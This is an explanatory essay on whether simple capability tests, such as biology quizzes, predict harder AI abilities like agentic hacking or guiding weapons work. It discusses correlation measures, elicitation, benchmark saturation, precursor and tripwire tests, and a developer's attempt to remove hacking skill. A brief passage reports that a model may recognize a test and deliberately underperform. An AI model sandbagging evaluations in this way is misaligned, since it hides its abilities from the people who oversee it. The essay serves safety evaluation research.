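# Whether simple capability measurements, such as tests of biology knowledge, predict an AI model's harder general abilities

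## Simple and hard capabilities, and what counts as predicting one from the other

Capability evaluation measures what AI models can do. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Some abilities are quick and easy to measure, because an evaluator can give a model a few hundred exam questions and count the right answers. Others are slow and difficult to measure, such as building working software without supervision or helping a novice through an experiment. Most of the concern about misuse of AI, and about AI systems escaping human control, is about these harder-to-measure abilities. If exam scores predicted them well, developers and governments could learn much of what they need to know from a short exam.

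Two tasks illustrate the gap between simple and hard capabilities. The first, a biology exercise from the educational publisher Pearson, concerns a protein that a cell makes in its rough endoplasmic reticulum, a network of internal membranes. The protein later appears, slightly altered, in the cell's outer membrane, and the student picks which of five structures probably altered it (the answer is the Golgi apparatus). Anyone who has read the chapter needs less than a minute. The second task comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Marcus describes it in *The latest AI scaling graph* as writing code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without counting any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, or about three working days.

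A simple capability, such as answering a biology question, is a narrow ability that short, self-contained questions can test. A hard capability is a broad ability that needs many steps, judgement and action, such as finishing a software project or guiding laboratory work.

### What "simple" can mean

A task can be simple in at least four ways: it can be narrow, short, easy to score or easy for people. The question about the cell is simple in all four ways, which makes it easy to forget that a task can be simple in one way but not in others.

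FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, is very hard to do but easy to score. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, explain that each problem takes specialists hours and sometimes days, yet the answer is often a single large number that a computer can check immediately and that a guesser has less than a 1% chance of getting right. The payment task is long, but it too can be checked automatically. Witkin emphasizes this in *Against the METR graph*, quoting METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real work: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements, and no task involves dealing with other agents. By contrast, most adults can write a letter of condolence in a quarter of an hour, but there is no answer key for scoring it.

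Narrowness is also hard to define. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 academic and professional subjects, so it is broad, but every question is short and multiple-choice. Questions that are easy for people also aren't necessarily easy for models. GPQA is a science test with questions that a simple internet search won't answer. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares the difficulty labels that question writers assigned in GPQA-Diamond, a version of that test, with how difficult the questions were for language models, and the two match only weakly.

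So the meaning of a finding that a simple test predicts a hard one depends on which of these properties separates the two tests. If both are scored automatically, the finding is poor evidence about work that only a person can judge. The bias toward automatically scored tests is hard to avoid, because evaluators build tests they can score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that choosing to automate can favour what a machine can easily score over the ability evaluators want to measure.

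### Benchmarks, agents and what a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent some phenomenon. For example, in GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

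A test score is different from the ability it is meant to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates this with mazes. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50%, but if the mazes were trivial then neither is any good, and two systems that both solve 99% may differ a great deal on larger mazes. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ greatly if the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

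An agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. The model issues a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The software around the model is called its scaffold. An agent test is a benchmark that requires the model to work this way. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known agent tests, the agent has to fix real bugs in open-source programs, and software tests check whether each fix works.

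*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well an agent can do post-training, the second stage of making a model. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns patterns from a huge body of data. This long and expensive stage produces a base model, which mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then uses further training on chosen examples and rewards for good output to make a model that follows instructions and works on problems. In *PostTrainBench*, the agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, one powerful chip and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. Its score is the finished model's score on the target benchmark, so a more ordinary test is used to measure a long, open-ended piece of engineering. The difference between base and post-trained models matters for prediction because post-training may greatly raise a model's scores on agent tests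 while barely changing its scores on knowledge tests. A relation between the two that holds among base models may therefore fail among post-trained ones.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. They may rewrite the prompt, supply tools, train the model further, or generate many answers and keep the best. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the possible gain to that from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. If evaluators put more effort into elicitation on the quiz than on the agent test, the relation between the two scores partly reflects that difference. Elicitation can also inflate scores when evaluators adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the reported result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science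 therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, adjusting on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

The last of these complications is saturation, which occurs when leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. For example, suppose the best model scores 93% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The paper's formula, which deliberately discounts the size of large tests, gives an uncertainty of about 8.8 percentage points. R is then 0.34 and the index is 0.89, near the top of the range the paper classes as high.

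If the same five models had scored between 20% and 22%, the index would be even higher, about 0.98, although the test would be far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and use "saturation" only for scores near the ceiling. A test on which models have reached human level may still be unsaturated, because their scores can differ above that level.

A saturated test cannot predict differences among the leading models, because it shows none. MMLU is close to saturated. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several models have scored above 90, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though cost or marketing can also explain an omission.

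### Measuring how well one score predicts another

Suppose five models take a biology quiz and an agent test, and an analyst fits a straight line to predict their agent scores from their quiz scores.

| Model | Biology quiz (%) | Agent test (%) | Prediction from the line (%) | Size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | −4.4 | 6.4 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 60 | 12 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
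| D | 70 | 27 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 42.8 | 7.2 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies each model's distance from the average quiz score by its distance from the average agent score. The products add up to 1,180. Dividing this by the largest sum possible with this much spread in the scores, about 1,249, gives a correlation of 0.95.

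Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores. Here it is 1 because both tests put the models in the same order. If D and E swapped places on the agent test, it would fall to 0.9. Some writers trust only the order. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher score is fair evidence of a better model, but that the size of the difference may mean almost anything.

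R-squared is the share of the variation in agent scores that the predictions account for. Dividing the sum of the squared errors (166) by the sum of the squared distances from the average agent score (1,559) and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.89. Mean absolute error is the average size of an error, which is 5.4 percentage points in the table.

All these figures come from models used to fit the line. A held-out prediction is one for models or tasks that were not used to fit the predictor, and it is a much stricter test. Suppose a sixth model, F, scores 90% on the quiz. The line predicts 54.6% on the agent test. If F actually scores 73%, the prediction is off by about 18 points, more than three times the average error in the table.

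The measures can also give very different results on held-out models. Suppose a predictor gives 40% and 44% for two new models whose true scores are 30% and 34%. It ranks them correctly, so both correlations are perfect, and the mean absolute error is 10 points. R-squared is −24, because predicting the average of the two true scores for both models would have given much smaller errors.

Part of the trouble with model F is the straight line itself, which has already assigned model A an impossible score below zero. Ability has no obvious upper limit, whereas a score has to stay between 0 and 1. The usual bridge between them is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

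score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the test (the ability at which a model scores one half) and *k* sets how steeply the score climbs. The invented agent scores follow such a curve, with the quiz score standing in for ability, *d* at 80 and *k* at 0.1. The curve gives model F a score of 73%. Ten more points on the quiz raise the agent score from 2% to 5% at the bottom of the curve and from 50% to 73% in the middle, so steady growth in ability can produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise in the score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the curve starts at 25%, the score expected from guessing. METR fits a logistic curve relating a model's success rate to task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

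### Four claims that people run together

A statement such as "biology scores predict dangerous abilities" may mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

Saying that one score predicts another may mean only that the two correlate among existing models. To show this, a researcher needs both scores for many models that differ substantially in ability. Five models are too few, because two unrelated tests would produce a Pearson correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Ten versions of one developer's model also aren't ten independent cases. Even a solid correlation may have little to do with biology, because larger and newer models tend to do better on nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a check for this. For example, if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate with scores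 on another no more strongly than with scores on geography trivia, they are evidence of general benchmark performance, not of mathematical ability in particular.

A stronger claim is that the simple score predicts the hard one for a new model. Burden regards prediction as the core of evaluation and compares it to university entrance tests, which matter because admissions offices expect them to predict how a student will do later. Supporting this claim requires predicting the hard scores of models left out of the fitting, preferably whole model families, since a new model often resembles its predecessor closely enough to make prediction easy. The errors also need to be compared with those of a simple baseline, such as a guess from the model's release date alone, because there is little reason to run a test that predicts no better.

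Predicting beyond the observed range is harder still. The straight line and the logistic curve both fit models A to E tolerably, and nobody could be sure from noisy scores which was right, but their predictions for model F differ by 18 points. Testing this kind of prediction requires fitting the predictor only on weaker models and then trying it on stronger ones or, better, publishing a forecast before the stronger models exist. Leaving out models at random is not enough, because the predictor is still fitted on models both weaker and stronger than each omitted one. Every precursor test, which measures an ability expected to appear before a dangerous one, depends on this kind of extrapolation.

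Finally, someone may mean that raising one score raises the other. Even a high correlation is weak evidence for this, because more computation and better data in training can raise both scores without either affecting the other. The direct test is to take copies of one model, train some further on biology and the others for just as long on something else, and see whether their agent scores diverge. A causal link can also exist without a correlation. If laboratory work requires certain facts and every current model can supply them, differences in quiz scores will not predict differences in laboratory performance, but removing those facts would still make that performance worse. A developer who filters biology out of the training data to make a model less useful to a weapon-maker is relying on the causal claim, and needs evidence from models trained with and without the filter.

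## Why the most feared abilities may be the least predictable, and how simple tests could still help

Forecasts matter most for the abilities that could do the most damage, and there is an argument that these abilities are also the hardest to forecast. It has three premises:

1. The gravest harms from AI need general problem-solving or sustained action.
2. Abilities of this kind combine many skills, are costly to test and have few past examples to learn from.
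3. Abilities with these features are the hardest to forecast.

If all three are true, the most feared abilities are the least predictable.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, accepts nearly all of this argument. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, it wrote that most of the catastrophic risks that concern it come from agents, which could pursue goals of their own or automate dangerous research. It added that many important abilities are expensive and difficult to test reliably, and that evaluators can see what models do now but struggle to predict what they will do in the future. It didn't make premise 3's further claim that these abilities are harder to predict than all others. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry about the shortage of past examples. They write that forecasters could earn trust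 through a good track record, but that none existed at the time, and that few generations of models may remain before one is dangerous.

Combining many skills makes prediction harder because a small error in measuring success on single steps can become a large error in predicting success on the whole task. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model must get every step right, and an evaluator measures its success rate on single steps as 95%, give or take two percentage points. The chance of finishing the task is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%, but it would be 11% if the single-step rate were 93% and 40% if it were 97%.

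Mistakes often aren't fatal, so the task is easier than this arithmetic implies. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recovered from failed approaches during long hacking tasks. But recovering from mistakes is itself an ability that a test of single steps doesn't measure.

Premise 3 is the least secure. A broad ability can be easier to forecast than a narrow one because surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average. A country's economic output is easier to forecast than one company's sales for the same reason. Broad abilities may also be easier to forecast if a general factor, a single dimension along which many scores rise and fall together, accounts for most of the differences between models. Narrow abilities can also change abruptly, as the hacking scores below show.

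Premise 1 is also disputed, since some feared harms may need only a narrow skill. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) lists six abilities that might justify costly precautions. One, automating AI research, fits the premise well. Another is finding and exploiting software flaws, which Karnofsky lists separately from general hacking because a model could excel at it without the broader ability. The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two exploits (techniques for taking advantage of a flaw) and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

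Karnofsky thinks it's unclear whether finding flaws is enough to cause a catastrophe. Software developers could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, and a damaging attack takes more than an exploit. The danger would come if models found so many valuable exploits that defenders couldn't keep up. Still, the example limits how far the argument applies, because when a harm requires mainly a narrow skill, evaluators can test that skill directly and have less need to predict it from something else.

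### Three ways a simple test could inform

A simple test could help predict one of the remaining, broader abilities by measuring something that ability requires, a simpler ability that shares a cause with it, or part of the hard task itself.

One way simple tests can help is by checking for knowledge that a harder ability requires. If nobody can guide a novice through making a virus without knowing basic virology, then a model that doesn't know basic virology can't do it either. A model that passes a basic virology test may still lack the harder ability. Failing the test makes that ability less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a capable model may fail by accident or because the evaluator prompted it badly.

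In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, so the probability that a given model is dangerous is 10% before any test. Dangerous models pass a simple test 95% of the time, and the others 60% of the time. So 95 dangerous models and 540 others pass, and a pass raises the probability of danger only to 95/635, or about 15%. Of the 365 models that fail, 5 are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability to about 1.4%.

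The test loses its value as the other models improve:

| Share of other models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the test result is not evidence for or against the harder ability, although the ability the test measures may be as necessary as ever. A biology quiz that nearly every new model passes is an example, however useful it was when new.

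Two measurements can also be correlated because they share a cause. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, more computation and better training data can improve a model's scores on both a quiz and an agent test, so the quiz can help predict the agent test score even if the agent never uses any facts from it.

This kind of evidence depends on developers continuing to train models in ways that raise both scores together. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, a score that predicts hacking ability for models trained in the usual way could overestimate it for distilled ones.

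Finally, a test can measure part of the hard task. In one of the two institutes' tests, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average, and the US models most capable at hacking reached 28.5. Counting steps can show differences between models before any of them completes the attack. On its hardest set of hacking problems, Irregular likewise found that Kimi K3 made meaningful progress without a single verified solution, so a score based only on complete solutions would have been zero.

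But component tests can give false reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model may pick up a missing skill during the task from information in its prompt. Even a model that narrowly fails every component test might therefore succeed at the whole task. This makes component tests more useful for showing that a model is getting close to succeeding than for showing that it can't succeed.

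### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, along with an unusual comparison relevant to the idea of necessary conditions. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company didn't want to release weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

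*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, during development, Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, which a model sees between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

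Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and it had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

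About five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 survived the cuts. The effect looks bigger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the test may have had only 21 tasks, because all the published percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the version without cuts, 17 for the released model, 7 for Kimi K3, and 18 for a rival model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7%. If so, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the version without cuts. If those were the only two tasks on which the versions differed, both differences would favor the same version half the time by chance alone. The ten-task gap between Kimi K3 and the released model is much harder to attribute to chance.

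The result is evidence against one version of the necessary-condition claim, that a model needs specialized hacking material in its later training to become good at hacking. A regulator who judged the released model safe because Moonshot had removed that material would have been badly wrong. The model apparently learned most of the skills it needed from general coding practice.

This result is weaker evidence about whether hacking requires security knowledge. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept much of what Kimi K3 had already learned about security. A direct check would be to give both versions a quiz on security facts as well as the exploit test. If the filtered model failed the quiz and still solved 81% of the exploit tasks, a low quiz score could not rule out hacking ability. If it passed the quiz,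 the filtering had failed to remove the knowledge. Even a model that lacked the facts might solve the tasks if a search tool supplied them.

The same release also shows that two related scores can rise by very different amounts. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, Kimi K3 scored 55.95% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%. The hacking score rose by almost 48 points. We would expect both scores to rise if they shared a cause, but nobody would have guessed the size of the hacking gain from the coding gain alone.

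### What a precursor test assumes

Safety policies at AI companies often rely on precursor tests. In the procedure Barnett and Thiergart describe, evaluators work out how a future model could cause harm, decide which abilities would have to come first, and design tasks to measure those abilities. If a model succeeds at the tasks, the developer stops until it has strong enough precautions. Otherwise, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model.

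This assumes, first, that the precursor is necessary. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities are likely to come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they know of no good method for establishing the order in general. If evaluators know the field as well as human attackers do, they can probably foresee the routes those attackers will take. But an AI system acting on its own might find a route that bypasses the precursor.

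Another assumption is that the evaluators have brought out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold, on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With better scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. In the invented example, if weak elicitation made 30 of the 100 dangerous models fail the simple test instead of 5, and the other models' results stayed the same, the probability that a model that failed was dangerous would be 30/390, or 7.7%, more than five times the original figure.

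The precursor must also appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for a test to fall between them. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Suppose a developer tests at 1, 6 and 36 units. If the precursor appears at 8 units and the dangerous ability at 24, the test at 6 finds nothing and the test at 36 comes too late. If the dangerous ability appears only at 50, the test at 36 gives a warning. To be sure of a warning, the developer needs a gap of at least sixfold, and nobody knows how to measure the gap in advance. New training methods or better scaffolding can also take a model from the precursor to the dangerous ability without any increase in raw computation.

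There may be no gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, because a third factor, such as a general improvement in reasoning, could produce both at once. The more strongly the simple and hard abilities depend on a shared cause, the better the simple score predicts the hard score, but the more likely both abilities are to appear together. A test that predicts well can therefore give little early warning. For a warning, evaluators need an ability that reliably appears first, and a high correlation between two scores doesn't show which ability does.

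Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. The testers may not have elicited it well, or the model may have recognized the test and deliberately performed badly. In *Declare and Justify*, they ask regulators to make developers state and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate.

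A failed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but most decisions depend on how probable the danger is, and some failures make it much less probable. A model that can't begin an easy version of a task, even after several teams have made serious attempts to elicit the ability, is much less worrying than one that falls just short. Karnofsky similarly argues that the 2024 models that did poorly on easy evaluations were, on most interpretations, far from the dangerous thresholds. The real disagreement is about how large a jump from a failed test to a dangerous ability is plausible. Researchers can study this by comparing early tests with later results, as Apollo Research has since done for tests of scheming.

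### Harder tests, and easy tests that trigger them

If a model fails a sound necessary-condition test, its developer can be reassured, but a pass doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a model passes a quiz on virus biology. Critics can say that laboratory work requires more than facts, so evaluators ask the model to find mistakes in experimental procedures. If it passes that test too, critics can say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. Each objection is reasonable, and each new test is a little harder, but a model could pass every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards or a halt in development.

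One argument for harder tests is that evaluators should start by asking what result would convince a sceptic. For biological weapons, one proposal is a randomized trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet, and all would get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. The internet-only group is essential because if most people succeeded without AI, restricting the model would do little good. Researchers have since run a randomized trial with novices in a real laboratory.

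In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 100 dangerous models pass a hard test of this kind and only 18 of the 900 others do. A pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 60/78, or 77%, which could justify a costly response. A failure lowers it to 40/922, or about 4.3%, which is less reassuring than the 1.4% from the simple test. A very hard test is therefore not better than an easy one in every way, because some dangerous models will fail it.

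Karnofsky combines the two kinds of test. A tripwire is an ability that would make strong precautions necessary, and a company commits in advance to having those precautions in place, delaying the model if necessary. One tripwire is the ability to advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Each tripwire is paired with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, evaluators would test whether a model can guide an amateur through all of a safe task of similar difficulty. For finding software flaws, researchers would get early access to a model, and evaluators would check whether they found flaws at a significantly higher rate.

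A model that passed a limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability, because success under controlled conditions doesn't guarantee success in the world. But no practical test could then show that the model lacks it, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. A team can also design any quick test that it can argue is a prerequisite for passing the limit evaluation. Poor results on the quick test are then evidence that the model lacks the tripwire ability.

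This suggests that harder tests aren't needed everywhere, because an easy test is acceptable if it triggers the hard one in time. In the original example, a developer who gave the hard test only to models that passed the simple one would run 635 hard tests instead of 1,000 and would overlook 5 dangerous models. If the other models improved until 95% of them passed, the developer would have to run 950 hard tests but would still overlook only 5. Using the saturated test as a trigger would therefore waste money without being less safe, but a model's failure on it would no longer be any reassurance that the model isn't dangerous.

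The reply works only if the developer sets the easy score that triggers the hard test low enough. If easy scores predict hard ones poorly, the developer has to run the hard test even on models with mediocre easy scores, and much of the saving is lost. The hard test can also finish too late. Kimi K3 was already public in July 2026, and about three months later its successor had raised the share of Moonshot's exploit tasks solved from a third to four-fifths. A laboratory trial that takes three months, after more months of planning and recruitment, could easily produce results for a model that a much stronger one has already replaced. The developer therefore needs to have the hard test ready before the easy one triggers it, or be willing to pause while it runs.

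## Measuring whether a model knows and understands facts about biology

A biology quiz can predict a harder ability, or help a developer decide when to run a harder test, only if its score reflects what the model knows. A model can pick the right answer without knowing the fact, or be marked wrong despite knowing it. It can also state a fact correctly but be unable to use it. These errors can be large enough to change which of two models appears to know more.

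### What the main biology tests ask

MMLU contains the easiest biology questions in common use. Its subjects include high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free material online. GPQA's biology questions are much harder. Specialists who had or were pursuing doctorates wrote them, and other specialists in the same fields answered about 65% correctly across the test's three sciences.

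WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) relates more directly to concerns about misuse. Subject specialists wrote the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology part, which cover facts and techniques that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, think many of the questions resemble a science quiz. They suggest this may be because WMDP's makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure practical laboratory skill.

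LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests models on the work of a research assistant, such as reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences and correcting laboratory procedures. In one part, ProtocolQA, models must find errors that the question writers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make, and add that someone in a laboratory could look up the correct procedure.

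The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. Answering the questions, which often include an image, requires practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. The test excludes overtly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

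The experts' low scores don't show that they knew little, because the VCT gives no partial credit. Each question presents between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. If at least one statement is correct, a random guess succeeds one time in 15 with four statements and one time in 1,023 with ten. The rule also lowers the scores of people who know most of the answer. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get a seven-statement question completely right only 21% of the time. At 92% per statement, that rises to 56%, so a moderate difference in knowledge can produce a much larger difference in scores.

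Those two invented scores happen to be close to the real scores for experts and the best open-weight model on the newest version of VCT. The real scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which compares the company's model Beam with 12 other open-weight models on four SecureBio tests. For VCT, it uses only the 107 questions that don't need an image. The table adds scores for two closed OpenAI models, which SecureBio tested before their release.

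| Test | Human experts | Best of 13 open-weight models, November 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% (text-only questions) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular biology: routine laboratory methods | median below 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human pathogens: practical laboratory knowledge | median below 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% | — |
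| World-Class Biology: rare specialist knowledge, written answers | mean below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 68% |

The OpenAI models took an earlier version of VCT, so the VCT scores are only roughly comparable across the row. The gap between models and people is much too large for that to matter. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* finds that the model outscored every human expert on each of the four tests.

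The older tests are of little use for comparing leading models. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, and the best systems were also close to the maximum score on the biology questions in MMLU and GPQA. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) likewise called many biology tests "pretty much saturated". VCT isn't saturated, because the leading scores are still far from 100%.

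Even so, VCT and its companion tests separate the leading models poorly. On the pathogen test, the five best open-weight models scored between 60% and 61%, a pattern that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Kimi K3 led on molecular biology and rare knowledge but was six points behind GLM-5.2 on virology. With only 107 virology questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about five points, so a different set could easily have put Kimi K3 ahead. Running the same test again doesn't reduce this error. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, a margin that can only reflect variation between repeated runs. The choice of VCT's 322 questions adds an uncertainty of up to about three points.

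Related questions further increase the uncertainty. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that answers to some questions remained correlated even after adjusting for the models' abilities. Such questions partly repeat each other, so a test that contains them provides less information than its length suggests. World-Class Biology may have this problem because its 96 questions are based on only 46 research scenarios.

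A real difference between two biology scores may also reflect a narrow part of the subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for the life sciences, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical test it lists except one on virology troubleshooting, and that it hadn't trained the model specifically on virology. Anyone who uses a biology score as a predictor therefore has to specify which test it comes from.

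### Right answers without knowledge

Guessing is the easiest of these problems to correct. If a model knows a share *p* of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, it will score *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. A score of 52.8% then implies that it knows about 37% of the answers. The correction fails if a model can guess better than chance.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of WMDP's biology questions. The formula that corrects for guessing would count 28% of the answers as known, although this method requires no knowledge of biology.

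O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with such clues by giving three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from chance. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been correct on only about 14%, so the same questions had clues that all three models could use. The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

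Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the highest of those scores, which Llama 3.3 achieved. That model's reported training data end in December 2023, about three months before WMDP became public.

The cleaned test is better but still contains clues. The published figures imply that the three models would still score between 27% and 34% on the 868 remaining questions if shown only the answer options. The cleaning may also have removed some good questions, because a reader who knows biology can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Doing so takes knowledge of biology, even if it isn't the knowledge the question was meant to test.

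A stricter approach hides the options. O'Brien and colleagues gave a model each question with one candidate answer at a time, measured the probability the model assigned to that answer, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This worked for 1,076 questions. The other 197 made no sense without visible options, for example because one option was "both A and C". Some of their results for small open-weight models are below.

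| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions removed | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| The researchers' own model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on WMDP when the answer options are shown, but lower when they are hidden. Hiding the options also eliminates Gemma's eight-point lead over the researchers' own model. That format has faults too, since a model may know the fact but expect different wording. Still, an analyst using WMDP scores to predict a harder ability would get different predictions for the same models depending on the format.

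O'Brien and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite biology papers so that they contained false information, and then trained models on the result. This often raised the models' biology scores, when it should have lowered them or left them unchanged. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, a rising score on this kind of test isn't always evidence that a model has learned anything true.

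Question wording and wrong answer keys also distort scores on benchmarks of every kind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Errors in the answer key matter more when scores are near the maximum. If one VCT question in ten had a wrong key, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score 90%. Nobody knows exactly how far the leading models are from the highest score that knowledge alone could earn.

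### Knowledge that a score misses

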